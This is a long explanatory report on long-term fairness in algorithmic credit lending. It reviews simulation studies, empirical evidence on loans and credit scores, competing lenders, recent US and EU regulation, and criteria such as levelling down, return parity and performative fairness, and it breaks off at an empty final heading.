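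SELLF closes nearly all of the gap, but it gives up 61 per cent of PPO's profit. Part of this loss comes from the risky loans that the algorithm needs to make to keep its predictions reliable. The last row is encouraging for a cautious lender, because the policy there stays within the tolerance and loses less profit (48 per cent), even though it breaks the rule that everyone must have some chance of a loan.

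SELLF earned more profit than the oracle because the oracle's training found a worse rule, so the result does not show that hidden repayments are harmless. A lender that sees everything can ignore the extra information, so its best rule must earn at least as much as SELLF at the same tolerance. The researchers also trained each method only once and repeated only the deployment, so some of the difference may be luck.

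None of the methods changed the population much. When the researchers instead aimed for equal qualification rates, every method ended with a gap of about 0.42, down from 0.43 at the start, and the oracle did no better. Most people with the lowest scores would default, so lending more to them lowers their scores in this simulation.

### The cost of experimenting on applicants

Random approvals cost the lender money and may harm the people who receive them. One lender in Liu and colleagues' experiment breaks even on borrowers with an 80 per cent chance of repaying. On average, a loan to someone with a 70 per cent chance loses that lender 0.1 but raises the borrower's score by 7.5 points. At 50 per cent, the lender loses money and the borrower's score falls on average. Random approvals are therefore much easier to defend for people whose chance of repaying is between the borrower's and the lender's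 break-even points than for people below both. But to identify that range, the lender has to know how loans change scores, which is part of what it is trying to learn.

Experimental loans also burden group B more, because it has more people whom a profit-maximising lender would refuse, so its members get more of these loans and more of the resulting defaults. Applicants have asked for the loan, but would not normally know that the lender expects it to fail. Two people with the same score may also get different decisions by lottery, or because the rule changed between their applications.

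Existing differences in leniency can replace some of the experiments. *Long-term Fairness with Selective Labels* describes a 2017 proposal by Lakkaraju and colleagues to use the records of lenient decision-makers to estimate how often people refused by stricter ones would have failed. Lenders also differ in their cut-offs, so a lender with a low cut-off already has evidence about applicants whom others turn away. There is no such evidence about applicants below the most lenient lender's cut-off, and the method does not account for decisions that change the applicants.

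Learning how borrowers respond also takes time. In a simulation, the lender learns whether a loan is repaid as soon as it makes the loan, and Rateike and colleagues point out that reinforcement learning has mostly succeeded in games and simulators with such instant feedback. If the lender waited 18 months for defaults to appear, as the Federal Reserve did, the cold start's eleven updates would take more than 16 years, and borrowers would live under poorly informed rules for most of that time. The SELLF paper leaves a version that learns from historical data to future work, because using a rule on real people just to learn from it may not be feasible when the stakes are high.

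### Finding out which assumptions matter

A lender can also use simulations, rather than experiments, to test whether not knowing how borrowers respond matters. *FairSense* (She, Biswas and colleagues, 2025) presents a tool that simulates a system under many combinations of design choices and assumptions about the world. For each combination, it repeats the random simulation until the average result is stable. It then uses a regression to estimate how much of the variation in long-run fairness comes from each choice or assumption, and from each pair of them.

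In the lending case, the lender either maximises profit or applies equal opportunity, and a default costs it 3 to 10 times what a repaid loan earns. The researchers assume that repaying adds 8 to 20 points to a borrower's score and defaulting subtracts 16 to 40, and they use three versions of how scores shift. They ran 6,844 simulations across the resulting 768 combinations.

| Source of variation in long-run fairness | Share explained |
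|---|---|
| Lending rule | 76.5% |
| Lender's loss on a default | 8.7% |
| Lending rule and loss on a default together | 8.7% |
| Points lost by defaulting | 1.4% |
| Lending rule and points lost by defaulting together | 1.4% |

The other ten terms, including the points borrowers gain by repaying, hardly mattered. On this evidence, a lender worried about long-run fairness should focus on choosing the rule before it tries to measure how many points borrowers lose by defaulting.

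In She and colleagues' simulation, the profit-maximising rule scored as fairer than equal opportunity, but this depends on how they measure fairness. They take the largest gap in approval rates between groups during the simulation and subtract the gap at the start. Suppose one rule has a gap of 30 points throughout and another starts at 5 and rises to 10. The first scores zero and the second scores 5, so the second looks worse although its gap is always smaller. The measure also concerns demographic parity, which equal opportunity does not try to achieve. They cite Liu and colleagues' work as support, but that work covers a single round, in which equal opportunity can help or harm.

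The ranking covers only the assumptions that someone chose to vary. The list has no separate entry for the points an applicant loses after a refusal, although models that differ on this point lead to opposite conclusions about fairness constraints. Adding one would take little computing time. When the tool simulated only 135 well-chosen combinations instead of all 768, the ranking of the important factors barely changed and the running time fell from 2.3 hours to 24 minutes.

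She and her colleagues did not check their simulations against real lending. They say that running a system under every combination to collect real outcomes would be extremely challenging and "ethically questionable". The tool therefore harms no applicants, but a lender cannot use it to find out which assumptions are true. The researchers suggest that once a system is in use, operators compare the changes they observe with those the model assumed, and correct the model when the two differ.

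## How far do the models match real lending?

The starting scores and default rates in most of these simulations come from the Federal Reserve's 2003 data, but each research team chose how many points a borrower gains by repaying and how many an applicant loses by defaulting or being refused.

The easiest way to compare these choices is to calculate how likely an applicant must be to repay for a loan to leave them better off, on average, than a refusal. In the middle setting that Valdrighi and colleagues used, repaying adds 75 points, defaulting subtracts 150 and being refused subtracts 50. A loan is better on average if 75ρ − 150(1 − ρ) > −50, where ρ is the repayment probability, so ρ must be above 44 per cent.

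| Model | Effect of a loan | Effect of a refusal | A loan is better above |
|---|---|---|---|
| Williams and Kolter | Keeps 99% of the person's repayment probability | Resets it to 20% | 20% |
| Valdrighi and colleagues | +37.5 to +150 if repaid, −150 if not | −50 | 33% to 53% |
| *Long-term Fairness with Selective Labels* | +1 or −1 on a ten-point scale | None | 50% |
| Liu and colleagues | +75 if repaid, −150 if not | None | 67% |

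An applicant with a 60 per cent chance of repaying benefits from a loan in the first three models and loses 15 points on average in the last. Many people who get a loan only because of a fairness constraint have about this chance of repaying.

### What loans do for people whom lenders normally refuse

Comparing approved and refused applicants is not enough to show how a loan affects borrowers, because lenders approve the people who look safer. Researchers need to compare similar applicants, some of whom received a loan by chance.

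The economists Dean Karlan and Jonathan Zinman worked with a South African consumer lender, which charged about 200 per cent a year, to reconsider a random selection of applicants it had narrowly turned down. Over the following year, the reconsidered applicants were more likely to have kept their jobs and less likely to go hungry than those who were not reconsidered. There was also some evidence that the loans were profitable. Refusal harmed these applicants, which fits the models at the top of the table better than the one at the bottom.

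Will Dobbie and colleagues studied the other half of the feedback, how scores affect credit. American credit reports drop a Chapter 13 bankruptcy after seven years and a Chapter 7 bankruptcy after ten, so the researchers compared the two kinds of filer around the seven-year mark. Removing the record raised people's credit scores and led them to borrow more on cards and mortgages, but it had almost no effect on their employment or earnings. Most of the simulations assume that anyone whose score rises also becomes more likely to repay. That is reasonable if the score rises because the person has paid off a loan, but not if it rises only because an old record was deleted.

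*Instant Loans Can Lift Subjective Well-Being* (2022) describes an experiment in which a digital lender in Nigeria automatically approved some applicants at random, including people below its minimum credit score. Among those low scorers, automatic approval raised an index of formal borrowing by 0.88 standard deviations and lowered an index of informal borrowing by 0.33. Many refused applicants had evidently been borrowing elsewhere. Credit bureaus rarely record informal loans, so a simulation that leaves a refused applicant's score unchanged may predict the score correctly but still misstate the person's debts.

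These studies mainly measure borrowing, work and well-being, and the loans were very different from an American credit card or mortgage. They are good evidence that a loan can help someone just below a cut-off, but they do not show whether the right figure for a repaid loan is 37 points or 150.

### Noisier scores for minority applicants

The simulations also depend on how well credit scores predict default. Blattner and Nelson (2021), in *How Costly is Noise?*, used differences in leniency among mortgage lenders to identify applicants on the margin of approval and measure how often they defaulted. If a lender's information is useless, marginal borrowers default as often as average ones. The difference grows as the information improves. Blattner and Nelson estimate that the noise in credit scores has a standard deviation 2.2 times higher for minority applicants than for others. Scores are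 also noisier for low-income applicants than for those with higher incomes.

Noise in credit files can produce unequal lending between groups that are equally creditworthy. Suppose half of each group would repay and the lender sees only whether an applicant's file is good or poor. In group A, 80 per cent of people who would repay have good files, as do 20 per cent of those who would default. Group B's files are noisier, so these shares are 65 and 35 per cent. Among people with good files, 80 per cent repay in group A and 65 per cent in group B. A lender that needs a 70 per cent repayment rate to break even approves good files in group A and nobody in group B, so the true positive rate is 80 per cent in group A and zero in group B.

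When the groups are equal in size, the most profitable way to meet equal opportunity is to approve everyone in group B with a good file and about four-fifths of the people in group A with one. Both true positive rates are then 65 per cent, and the lender gives up 69 per cent of its profit. If group B's files were as informative as group A's, the lender would double its profit without any constraint and the gap between the groups would disappear. When noise causes the gap, better data is a much cheaper remedy than separate cut-offs.

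Some evidence suggests that better prediction is possible. *Credit Scores* (2024) ranks consumers with its own model of default risk and finds that the model improves on the standard credit score most for people at the bottom of the distribution. The paper assumes that lenders would not change their terms in response, so it too leaves out feedback.

### When the rule also changes who applies

*Simulating Eutopia* is one of the few models in which lending also changes how often people apply. Its starting population comes from the UCI Adult dataset, American census records with no credit histories. The researchers predicted each person's chance of earning more than $50,000 from their age, education, working hours and investment income, and converted that chance into a starting wealth between $10,000 and $200,000.

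The researchers chose the lending assumptions themselves. Loans average about $30,000 at 18 per cent interest. A borrower who repays becomes richer by 17 per cent of the loan, while one who defaults loses nothing. Default risk runs from 5 per cent for the wealthiest members of each sex to 25 per cent for the poorest, so men and women are equally safe borrowers on average. Leaving aside the effect of recent approvals, a group 10 per cent richer than average applies about 20 per cent more often.

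The long-run wealth gap between men and women comes almost entirely from the number of loans they received. Under the equal-opportunity penalty, men received 318 loans each over the simulation and women 80. Allowing for defaults, each loan adds about $4,500 to a borrower's wealth, so men's 238 extra loans account for about $1.08 million of the $1.09 million gap. No one takes out 318 loans of this size in a lifetime, so the direction of the result matters more than the amount.

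Some earlier conclusions survive this change and others don't:

- *Equal opportunity does not guarantee equal outcomes.* This holds even more strongly. A lender that approved everyone met the criterion perfectly, yet the gap grew from about $13,000 to $3.3 million.
- *Groups with the same dynamics end up alike under a fixed rule.* This fails, because the richer group applies more often and so moves up faster. Wealth never falls in this model, so there is no stationary distribution for the groups to reach.
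- *Profit-maximising leaves a smaller gap than equal opportunity.* Alexander D'Amour and colleagues (2020) found this for credit scores in *Fairness Is Not Static*, the study of repeated lending that Srinivasan describes, but here the two rules left similar gaps.

The profit a lender gives up to close the wealth gap is also less certain than the headline result suggests. The lender that closed the gap and kept two-thirds of the maximum profit used a fixed weight on the gap that the researchers had chosen for that purpose. When the weight adjusted itself during the simulation, as it did for the other rules, the lender kept only about 17 per cent of the maximum profit.

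The model also measures equal opportunity in an unusual way. It counts people as creditworthy if the regression predicts an income above $50,000, whether or not they would repay. Even the riskiest borrowers repay three loans in four, so most of the people the model leaves out of its true positive rate would have repaid.

### Several fair lenders can make an unfair market

An applicant refused by one bank can try another. In *Fairness under Competition*, Gradwohl, Shapira and Tenneholtz (2025) therefore consider what share of the people in each group who would repay a loan get an offer from at least one of two lenders. They prove that this share can differ between groups even if each lender satisfies equal opportunity.

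Suppose each lender wrongly refuses 20 per cent of the would-be repayers in each group. For group A, the lenders use their own data and make independent mistakes, so both of them refuse only 4 per cent. For group B, they buy the same score from the same outside company and make identical mistakes, so both refuse 20 per cent. In group A 96 per cent of would-be repayers get an offer, and in group B 80 per cent do. In general, the gap is

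σ₁σ₂ × |k(A) − k(B)|,

where k is the correlation between the two lenders' decisions on a group's would-be repayers. For a lender that refuses a share β of them, σ is √(β(1 − β)). Here each σ is 0.4 and the correlations are 0 and 1, which gives 0.16.

A gap also opens if the lenders' markets overlap more in one group than in the other. If everyone in group A can apply to both lenders and everyone in group B can apply to only one, the shares are again 96 per cent for A and 80 per cent for B.

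Making each lender fairer can therefore make the market less fair. In one of their examples, each lender wrongly refuses 10 per cent of the would-be repayers in one group and 20 per cent in the other. The lenders make identical mistakes in the first group but only partly overlapping ones in the second, so 10 per cent of would-be repayers in each group get no offer. If each lender then meets equal opportunity by approving a random half of the second group's wrongly refused applicants, only 2.5 per cent of that group's would-be repayers get no offer, compared with 10 per cent of the first group's.

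Gradwohl and colleagues tested this on about 890,000 loans from Lending Club, an American online lender. The data do not include race, so they compared borrowers with and without a mortgage. In three experiments, two simulated lenders competed for the same borrowers. When the lenders had learned from 300 loans, adjusting each lender for equal opportunity widened the market-wide gap between the two groups in nearly four out of five runs. With 100,000 loans, it did so in 16 to 30 per cent of runs. The increases could be small, and in one run the gap grew from 0.02 to 0.44 percentage points.

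The long-run lending simulations described earlier have a single lender, so a refused applicant gets no loan. With competing lenders, a refused applicant may still build a good record elsewhere, and the harm from a refusal depends on whether the other lenders make the same mistakes.

### Interest, loan size, collateral and recessions

In most of the models a lender can only say yes or no. Real lenders also charge riskier borrowers more, lend them less or ask for security, and each of these changes the break-even point. If a default loses the whole loan and a repaid loan earns interest at rate r, a one-year loan breaks even at a repayment probability of

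1/(1 + r).

If a default loses the whole loan, a lender breaks even when 85 per cent of borrowers repay at 18 per cent interest, but when only 33 per cent repay at 200 per cent. Liu and colleagues' result that a profit-maximising lender never lowers a group's mean score therefore does not cover very expensive credit, which many people with low scores are offered.

Collateral has a similar effect. At 7 per cent interest, an unsecured loan breaks even when the chance of repayment is 93 per cent. If the lender can recover 80 per cent of the money by selling the borrower's house, the figure falls to 74 per cent. Such a loan can be safe for the lender even though the borrower may lose a home, a loss that a fixed penalty in credit score points does not capture.

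A lender could also satisfy equal opportunity as defined here and still charge group B higher rates or offer it smaller loans, because the criterion requires only that the lender approve the same share of would-be repayers in both groups.

The models also leave out recessions, which lower many people's chances of repaying at once, whatever the lending rule. If a larger share of group B than of group A is just above the cut-off, a lender that tightens its standards in response will refuse a larger share of group B's borrowers. A simulation with constant repayment probabilities omits these setbacks, so it probably makes the path to a fair stationary state look smoother than it would be.

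### What American law allows

Courts distinguish two kinds of discrimination in lending. Disparate treatment means treating people differently because of a protected characteristic such as race or sex. Disparate impact means that a neutral policy harms a protected group more than others without sufficient business justification. Kumar and colleagues explain that a lender accused of disparate impact could defend the policy as a business necessity, and the plaintiff could reply that the lender had refused a less discriminatory alternative. This gave lenders a legal reason to look for fairer scoring models, although as of 2022 nobody had successfully challenged credit scores on these grounds.

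The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) amended Regulation B, which implements the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, in April 2026. The CFPB's *Equal Credit Opportunity Act (Regulation B)* (2026) allows a statistical credit-scoring system to use age but no other protected characteristic. The amended text also states that the Act does not provide for an "effects test", the regulation's name for disparate impact. Neutral criteria remain illegal if they act as proxies for a protected characteristic and the lender intends them to help or harm people on that basis.

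The CFPB argues that the Act bans discrimination "on the basis of" certain characteristics and has no language about effects, unlike the laws under which the Supreme Court has accepted disparate-impact claims. It also worries that the threat of liability leads lenders to take protected characteristics into account. Opponents cite a 1976 Senate report, which says courts and agencies may look at the effects of a lender's practices. The Supreme Court has never ruled on whether this Act allows disparate-impact claims. According to Greenberg Traurig's *CFPB Final Rule Revises ECOA Framework, Narrows Disparate Impact and Discouragement Standards* (2026), the CFPB's rule took effect on 21 July 2026, and it is unclear whether courts will agree with it.

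Like the CFPB and other federal agencies, the Federal Trade Commission no longer enforces disparate-impact claims. It stopped in August, according to Berry (2026) in *FTC, like CFPB and others, won't enforce disparate impact*. In October, the National Urban League and a Massachusetts association of community development corporations sued to overturn the CFPB's changes, according to Rouzer (2026) in *Trump Administration Sued Over Rollback of Fair Lending Protections*. This was the second such suit, according to the title of Law360's *CFPB Faces 2nd Suit Over Bid To 'Erase' Fair Lending Rules*.

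Disparate impact remains part of American law. The Supreme Court accepted it in 2015 under the Fair Housing Act, which covers mortgages, and the CFPB's rule does not change that Act. California, Massachusetts and New Jersey also keep their own strict anti-discrimination rules, according to American Banker's *CFPB finalizes new ECOA rule in major fair lending pivot*.

### The EU AI Act

The European Union regulates credit-scoring systems more than the pattern of approvals. Its AI Act classifies AI systems that assess people's creditworthiness as high-risk, except those used to detect fraud. High-risk systems need risk management, suitable data, documentation and human oversight, but the Act does not require equal approval rates or equal true positive rates. It lets providers use sensitive data such as ethnicity to detect and correct bias, under strict conditions. These duties were due to apply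 from 2 August 2026, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing them to 2 December 2027 at the latest. When lenders must comply depends on whether that amendment became law.

### Which of the rules could a bank use?

The table applies the CFPB's current text to the rules in the earlier sections, for an American bank that lends for profit.

| Rule | Lawful? |
|---|---|
| One profit-maximising cut-off for everyone | Yes |
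| Equal opportunity or demographic parity, with a cut-off for each race or sex | No, this is disparate treatment |
| A fair stationary target, with approval chances that depend on race or sex | No, for the same reason |
| One lower cut-off for everyone, chosen to raise scores within a budget | Yes |
| Random approvals below the cut-off, with the same odds for everyone | Probably |
| One scoring model that ignores race but is tuned to equalise true positive rates between races | Unclear, because the tuning is meant to help a protected group |

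The lawful options are less targeted. In the first example, with a hundred applicants in each group and a break-even point of 0.6, equal opportunity cost the lender 10 per cent of its profit and closed a 30-point gap in true positive rates. If the lender instead lowers the cut-off for everyone and approves the middle band in both groups, the true positive rates become 97 per cent in group A and 84 per cent in group B, and profit falls from 30 to 25. The lender loses 17 per cent of its profit and still has a 13-point gap, because it also makes loss-making loans to group A.

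A special purpose credit programme lets a lender design loans for people who would otherwise be refused. Lenders could once limit these loans to members of a disadvantaged group, but the CFPB no longer lets for-profit lenders use race, colour, national origin or sex to decide who is eligible. The National Consumer Law Center, an advocacy group that helps represent the plaintiffs in the October suit, says in *CFPB Guts Core Equal Credit Opportunity Act Protections in Regulation B* that this change practically eliminates such programmes. In August seven federal agencies also withdrew 2022 guidance that encouraged the programmes, as Volkova (2026) reports in *Federal agencies reverse Biden-era credit guidance*.

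The new ban does not cover non-profit lenders. They may still run programmes for an economically disadvantaged class of people and require members to share a protected characteristic, as long as the purpose is not to evade the law. These lenders would have the most legal room to try a rule that treats the groups differently.

A bank is allowed to measure its own true positive rates by race. Regulation B lets lenders ask applicants their race for a voluntary self-test but bars lenders from using the answers in credit decisions. According to Kumar and colleagues, few lenders run such tests, possibly because they fear the results would support claims against them. Regulators have sometimes estimated race from surnames and addresses instead.

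## Which fairness criteria hold up when decisions change the population?

A bank that finds its true positive rates equal across groups still knows little about how its borrowers are faring. In the Low and High example, equal opportunity holds in several very different stationary states. Low applicants in that example repay with probability 0.6 and High applicants with probability 0.9, and a loan adds 0.30 to a Low applicant's chance of rising to High. Some of the rules below refuse High applicants, so the example also assumes that refused and approved High applicants are equally likely to fall to Low (10 per cent a round in group A, 15 per cent in group B).

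| Rule, once the shares have settled | True positive rate, A and B | At High, A and B | Would repay, A and B | Loans per 100 members, A and B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High applicants only | 60% and 33% | 50% and 25% | 75% and 67.5% | 50 and 25 |
| 56% of A's High applicants, all of B's | 33% and 33% | 50% and 25% | 75% and 67.5% | 28 and 25 |
| All High applicants and 18% of B's Low | 60% and 60% | 50% and 41% | 75% and 72% | 50 and 52 |
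| Everyone | 100% and 100% | 80% and 70% | 84% and 81% | 100 and 100 |
| Everyone in A; all Low and 21% of High in B | 100% and 39% | 80% and 70% | 84% and 81% | 100 and 45 |

Researchers have proposed four families of fairness criteria for a population that changes, and each allows some outcome its supporters would probably not want.

| What must be equal | When | What the criterion can miss |
|---|---|---|
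| True positive rates | In every round | Equality reached by refusing good applicants |
| True positive rates | At the stationary state | The same, and unequal rates on the way there |
| Scores or qualification rates | At the stationary state | Refusals of people who would repay |
| Benefit added up over time | Over all rounds | Who was refused early, and how few people qualify |

### Levelling down

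The lender can equalise true positive rates at 33 per cent by refusing 44 per cent of group A's High applicants. Nobody in group B gets an extra loan and nobody's score improves. If the groups are the same size, the lender also loses 30 per cent of its profit.

A myopic lender might still choose to refuse High applicants in group A. Suppose it breaks even at 0.8 and starts from the shares in the top row, with 50 per cent of group A and 25 per cent of group B at High. To raise group B's true positive rate to 60 per cent, it would have to approve 40 per cent of that group's Low applicants, at a loss of 0.06 per member of the group. Refusing enough High applicants in group A to equalise the rates would cost 0.022 per member of that group, which is less in total if group B makes up more than about 27 per cent of applicants. The refusals leave everyone's score distribution unchanged, so the lender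 would make the same choice in every round. If the groups are equal in size, it loses 30 per cent of its profit each time, while a lender that aimed for a fair stationary state would lend to 18 per cent of group B's Low applicants and lose 7 per cent.

*The Unfairness of Fair Machine Learning* (2023) uses "levelling down" to mean achieving fairness by making every group worse off or by bringing better-off groups down to the level of the worst off. It traces the problem to measures that record only how a good is distributed between groups, so that a correction can only change the distribution. It argues that researchers do not do the analysis needed to justify levelling down, and proposes judging systems by the harm they do. In lending, a simple safeguard is to require that no group's true positive rate falls below the rate a profit-maximising lender would give it. This excludes the 33 per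 cent state and keeps the other two states with equal rates.

The gap between the groups can also be a poor guide to how group B is treated along the way. Under the fixed 18 per cent rule, group B's true positive rate, the share of its would-be repayers who get a loan, starts at 45 per cent, 15 points behind the other group's. Under levelling down there is no gap in the first round, but group B's rate is only 33 per cent.

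### Equal scores and equal qualification

Rateike and colleagues give a stricter target as an example, in which each score must be held by the same share of every group. *Long-Term Fairness Inquiries and Pursuits in Machine Learning* (Gohar, Tang and colleagues, 2024) describes a related criterion, K-step tier balancing. It requires people's underlying qualifications to be independent of group after K rounds of decisions, though the lender cannot observe those qualifications directly.

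Targets of this kind place no condition on who gets a loan. A non-profit lender with the qualification target could adopt the last rule in the first table. Suppose it breaks even at a repayment probability of 0.7 and needs the loans in each group to cover their own losses. Of 100 people in group B, 30 are Low, and lending to all of them loses 3.0. The lender recovers this by approving 15 of the 70 High applicants, about one in five, at a gain of 0.2 each. More High loans would not raise anyone's score in this example, so the lender has no reason to make them. Qualification rates are as high as if it lent to everyone, but it turns away 61 per cent of the people in group B who would repay.

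A lender told to minimise the gap in qualification can also make both groups worse off. The gap is 3 points if the lender approves everyone and 2.7 points under the 18 per cent rule, so the lender would choose the 18 per cent rule, which leaves both groups less able to repay than approving everyone would.

A lender can make the two groups' scores exactly equal, but this conflicts with equal opportunity unless the lender also refuses some High applicants. If it lends to all High applicants, a third of the Low applicants in group B and no Low applicants in group A, both groups settle at 50 per cent High. The true positive rate is then 60 per cent in group A and 73 per cent in group B.

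### Benefit added up over time

Wen and colleagues compare the groups' average benefit over time, measured separately from the lender's profit. *Towards Return Parity in Markov Decision Processes* (Chi, Shen and colleagues, 2021) defines a general criterion of this kind, return parity, which requires the two groups' returns to differ by at most ε. A group's return is the expected total of its rewards, with later rounds counting for less.

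The result depends on what counts as a benefit. In Wen and colleagues' loan model, the benefit is receiving a loan, so a loan that ends in default counts as much as one that is repaid. In the Low and High example, if the lender approves only High applicants in group A, it must approve all of group B's High applicants and one in six of group B's Low applicants to give both groups equal numbers of loans in the long run. If the benefit is time spent at High, the share of group B's Low applicants it must approve is one in three.

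Chi and colleagues prove that no lending rule can always achieve return parity. In their example, one state gives a reward, another gives none, and no decision moves anyone between them, so a group that starts in the rewarding state stays ahead forever. They also show that the size of the gap is limited by how much the groups differ in the rewards they receive, the rules applied to them, and the states they pass through. When the lender approves only High applicants, both groups face the same rule and the same reward for a loan, so the difference between 50 and 25 loans per 100 members comes entirely from the time they spend at High. Their algorithms therefore try to make the groups' states more alike. The researchers tested them on recommender systems, not on lending.

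Xu, Deng and colleagues (2024), in *Adapting Static Fairness to Sequential Decision-Making*, object to criteria that add up the gaps between groups from each round. Suppose one person in group A and 100 in group B apply in the first round, and the lender refuses them all. In the second round, 100 people in group A and one in group B apply, and the lender approves them all. The groups have equal approval rates in each round, so the gaps add up to zero, but 100 of 101 applicants in group A got a loan and only one of 101 in group B did. If group B's one loan had gone to a first-round applicant instead, the gaps would add up to nearly 100 points, even though group B would have the same number of loans. A lender that minimises the sum therefore has a reason to refuse group B's applicants when many of them apply.

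Their alternative, the long-term benefit rate, adds up first and divides afterwards. For equal opportunity it is

Σ γᵗ × (would-be repayers approved in round t) / Σ γᵗ × (would-be repayers in round t),

where γ is the weight that reduces the importance of later rounds. Without that weight, it is the pooled rate that D'Amour and colleagues measured in their lending simulations. In a version of the same simulated bank, Xu and colleagues' method reduced the gap to 0.02, which was 87.5 per cent less than the gap left by a bank that only maximised profit.

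Xu and colleagues acknowledge that the rate does not depend on how many people qualify. Levelling down at 33 per cent therefore satisfies the criterion, although they show that a lender can add a separate term for the number who qualify. A high rate in one round can also make up for a low one in another. If group A's true positive rate is 60 per cent in two rounds, and group B's is 45 per cent and then 75 per cent with equal numbers of would-be repayers, the totals match. The extra loans in the second round may not go to the people the lender refused in the first.

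Other criteria compare how much effort refused applicants would need to make to qualify. Equal recourse requires refused applicants in each group to be the same distance from the cut-off on average. A few people very far from the cut-off can distort this average, so a later criterion, equal improvability, requires that the same share of each group's refused applicants could qualify with limited effort. Gohar and colleagues point out that both criteria cover only one step at a time.

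### When lending changes who would repay

Equal opportunity compares people who would repay, but lending decisions may affect who those people are. Mishler and Dalmasso (2022), in *Fair When Trained, Unfair When Deployed*, show that a predictor can therefore meet a fairness criterion on past data and violate it in use, even if the applicants have not changed. Researchers call a prediction performative when the decisions based on it change the outcome it was meant to predict. If people of a certain kind get a loan with probability p, the chance of the outcome is

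(1 − p) × (chance without a loan) + p × (chance with a loan),

which changes whenever the lender changes p.

In one example, the outcome is becoming a homeowner. Low-income applicants have a 30 per cent chance without a loan and an 81 per cent chance with one. Lenders used to approve 30 per cent of them, so 45 per cent became homeowners, and a predictor trained on this record labels them as unlikely to do so. That label is right 55 per cent of the time in both the advantaged and disadvantaged groups. Suppose lenders then approve 90 per cent of low-income applicants in the disadvantaged group, as a form of affirmative action. Now 76 per cent of them become homeowners, and the label is right only 24 per cent of the time in that group. A second predictor, which met equalised odds on the past data, also violates it after this change because the extra loans alter the outcomes. Demographic parity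 does not use outcomes, so a change in lending does not affect it as long as the applicants stay the same.

Mishler and Dalmasso recommend counterfactual criteria, which use the outcome each person would have under one fixed decision. Repayment of a new loan already works this way, because nobody can repay a loan they did not get, so "would repay" means "would repay if approved". Many simulations instead use default on any account, taken from the 2003 data. People can fall behind on their accounts with or without a new loan, so a lender that changed its approvals could change these default rates and the true positive rates calculated from them.

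The counterfactual version stays valid only if the applicants themselves do not change, an assumption Mishler and Dalmasso make. Over many rounds, loans also change how many people would repay if approved. This is why, in the earlier example, the lender that approved only High applicants went from equal to unequal true positive rates, even though "would repay" was counterfactual throughout. Zezulka and Genin (2023), in *Performativity and Prospective Fairness*, conclude that criteria checked after training cannot address the worry behind them, that algorithms will make inequality worse. They propose using data collected before a system is used to estimate how it would change the inequalities that matter.

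### Criteria that conflict now but could agree later

Equalised odds, the stricter relative of equal opportunity, conflicts with another reasonable requirement, that borrowers in both groups repay at the same rate. Equal opportunity alone need not conflict with it: in the levelling-down state, all the borrowers are High applicants, and 90 per cent of them repay in each group. With Q, TPR and FPR as before, the repayment rate among borrowers is

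Q × TPR / (Q × TPR + (1 − Q) × FPR).

A lender might approve 80 per cent of qualified applicants (TPR) and 20 per cent of unqualified applicants (FPR) in both groups. If 75 per cent of applicants in group A and 50 per cent in group B are qualified, 92 per cent of borrowers in group A will repay, compared with 80 per cent in group B. In a static population, a lender can generally equalise TPR, FPR and borrowers' repayment rates across groups only if it predicts perfectly or the groups have equal qualification rates.

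Somerstep, Ritov and Sun (2024) argue in *Algorithmic Fairness in Performative Policy Learning* that a decision-maker can bring about equal qualification rates, which are usually treated as an exception that arises by chance. They study hiring, where workers decide how much to train in response to a firm's policy. Equality of responses means that both groups are equally productive once they have adjusted to the policy. Equality of treatment means that demographic parity, equalised odds and equal predictive values (the share of each kind of decision that turns out to be right) all hold at that point.

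If group B starts with lower skills or pays more for training, a firm that sets only one cut-off per group cannot equalise error rates without leaving group B behind. Equal error rates require the same cut-off for both groups, so the firm cannot set group B a different one to encourage it to train more.

The result changes if workers have many skills and can improve only some of them. The weight a firm gives to a trainable skill affects how much people invest in it, but the weight on a skill people cannot change affects only who is hired, so the firm can use it to balance the error rates. Somerstep and colleagues prove that many policies then satisfy both kinds of equality if there are enough skills. The proof assumes normally distributed skills, a particular form of training cost and only one source of disadvantage, though they also give a numerical example with two. Their algorithm requires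 a correct model of how people respond, and they do not analyze what happens before the population settles.

In the Low and High example, the lender can equalise both qualification rates and true positive rates across the groups because it sets separate approval rates for Low and High applicants in each group. It approves all of group A's High applicants and none of its Low ones, and in group B it approves 78 per cent of High applicants and a third of Low ones. In both groups, 75 per cent of people would repay and the true positive rate is 60 per cent. But 90 per cent of borrowers repay in group A and 81 per cent in group B, and the lender refuses more than a fifth of group B's High applicants and none of group A's. If the lender also had to equalise approval rates and borrowers' repayment rates, it would need the same approval probabilities in both groups. Group A would then keep a higher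 qualification rate, because its members rise from Low to High more easily and fall back less often.

### Where a gap in gains comes from

Lear and Zhang (2025), in *A Causal Lens for Learning Long-term Fair Policies*, define qualification gain parity, under which members of both groups can expect the same total improvement in their qualifications. They split any gap between the groups into three parts by comparing the lender's rule with two hypothetical rules. Under the first, the lender refuses everyone. Under the second, people move between scores as they do under the lender's actual rule, but each round's gain is calculated as if the lender had refused everyone in that round.

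The table applies this to a lender that approves everyone for two rounds, with half of each group starting at High. The figures are percentage-point changes in the share at High.

| Part | How to calculate it | Group A | Group B | Gap (A − B) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct effect | Actual rule minus the mixed one | +25.5 | +27.0 | −1.5 |
| Delayed effect | Mixed rule minus refusing everybody | −3.0 | −3.0 | 0 |
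| Spurious effect | Refusing everybody | 0 | −9.0 | +9.0 |
| Total | | +22.5 | +15.0 | +7.5 |

The loans themselves helped group B slightly more, because more of its members were at Low, where a loan makes a difference. The whole gap in favour of group A comes from what would have happened without lending. Since the lender already approves everyone, it can equalise the gains only by lending less to group A, which would again be levelling down. The other remedy is to change what makes group B's members fall back more often.

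Lear and Zhang relate the direct effect to benefit fairness, a criterion from earlier work by Plecko and Bareinboim. It requires that people who gain equally from a decision have the same chance of receiving it. In this example, a loan is worth the same to a Low applicant in either group, so the rule that approves 18 per cent of group B's Low applicants and none of group A's violates benefit fairness. Approving everyone satisfies it, but the direct effects still differ because a different share of each group is at Low.

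Qualification gain parity also does not account for where the groups started. If the qualified shares of two groups start at 50 and 25 per cent and both rise by 20 points, the gap remains 25 points. Lear and Zhang therefore add an imaginary earlier round in which the groups are identical, so the existing gap counts as part of the gain. In simulated lending with repayment probabilities estimated from two loan datasets, their method left a smaller gap in gains than three other methods. Adding benefit fairness tended to reduce the lender's profit. During training, the direct effect changed much more than the delayed effect, so the lender's rule may have little influence on the latter.

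### Equal treatment now or better outcomes later

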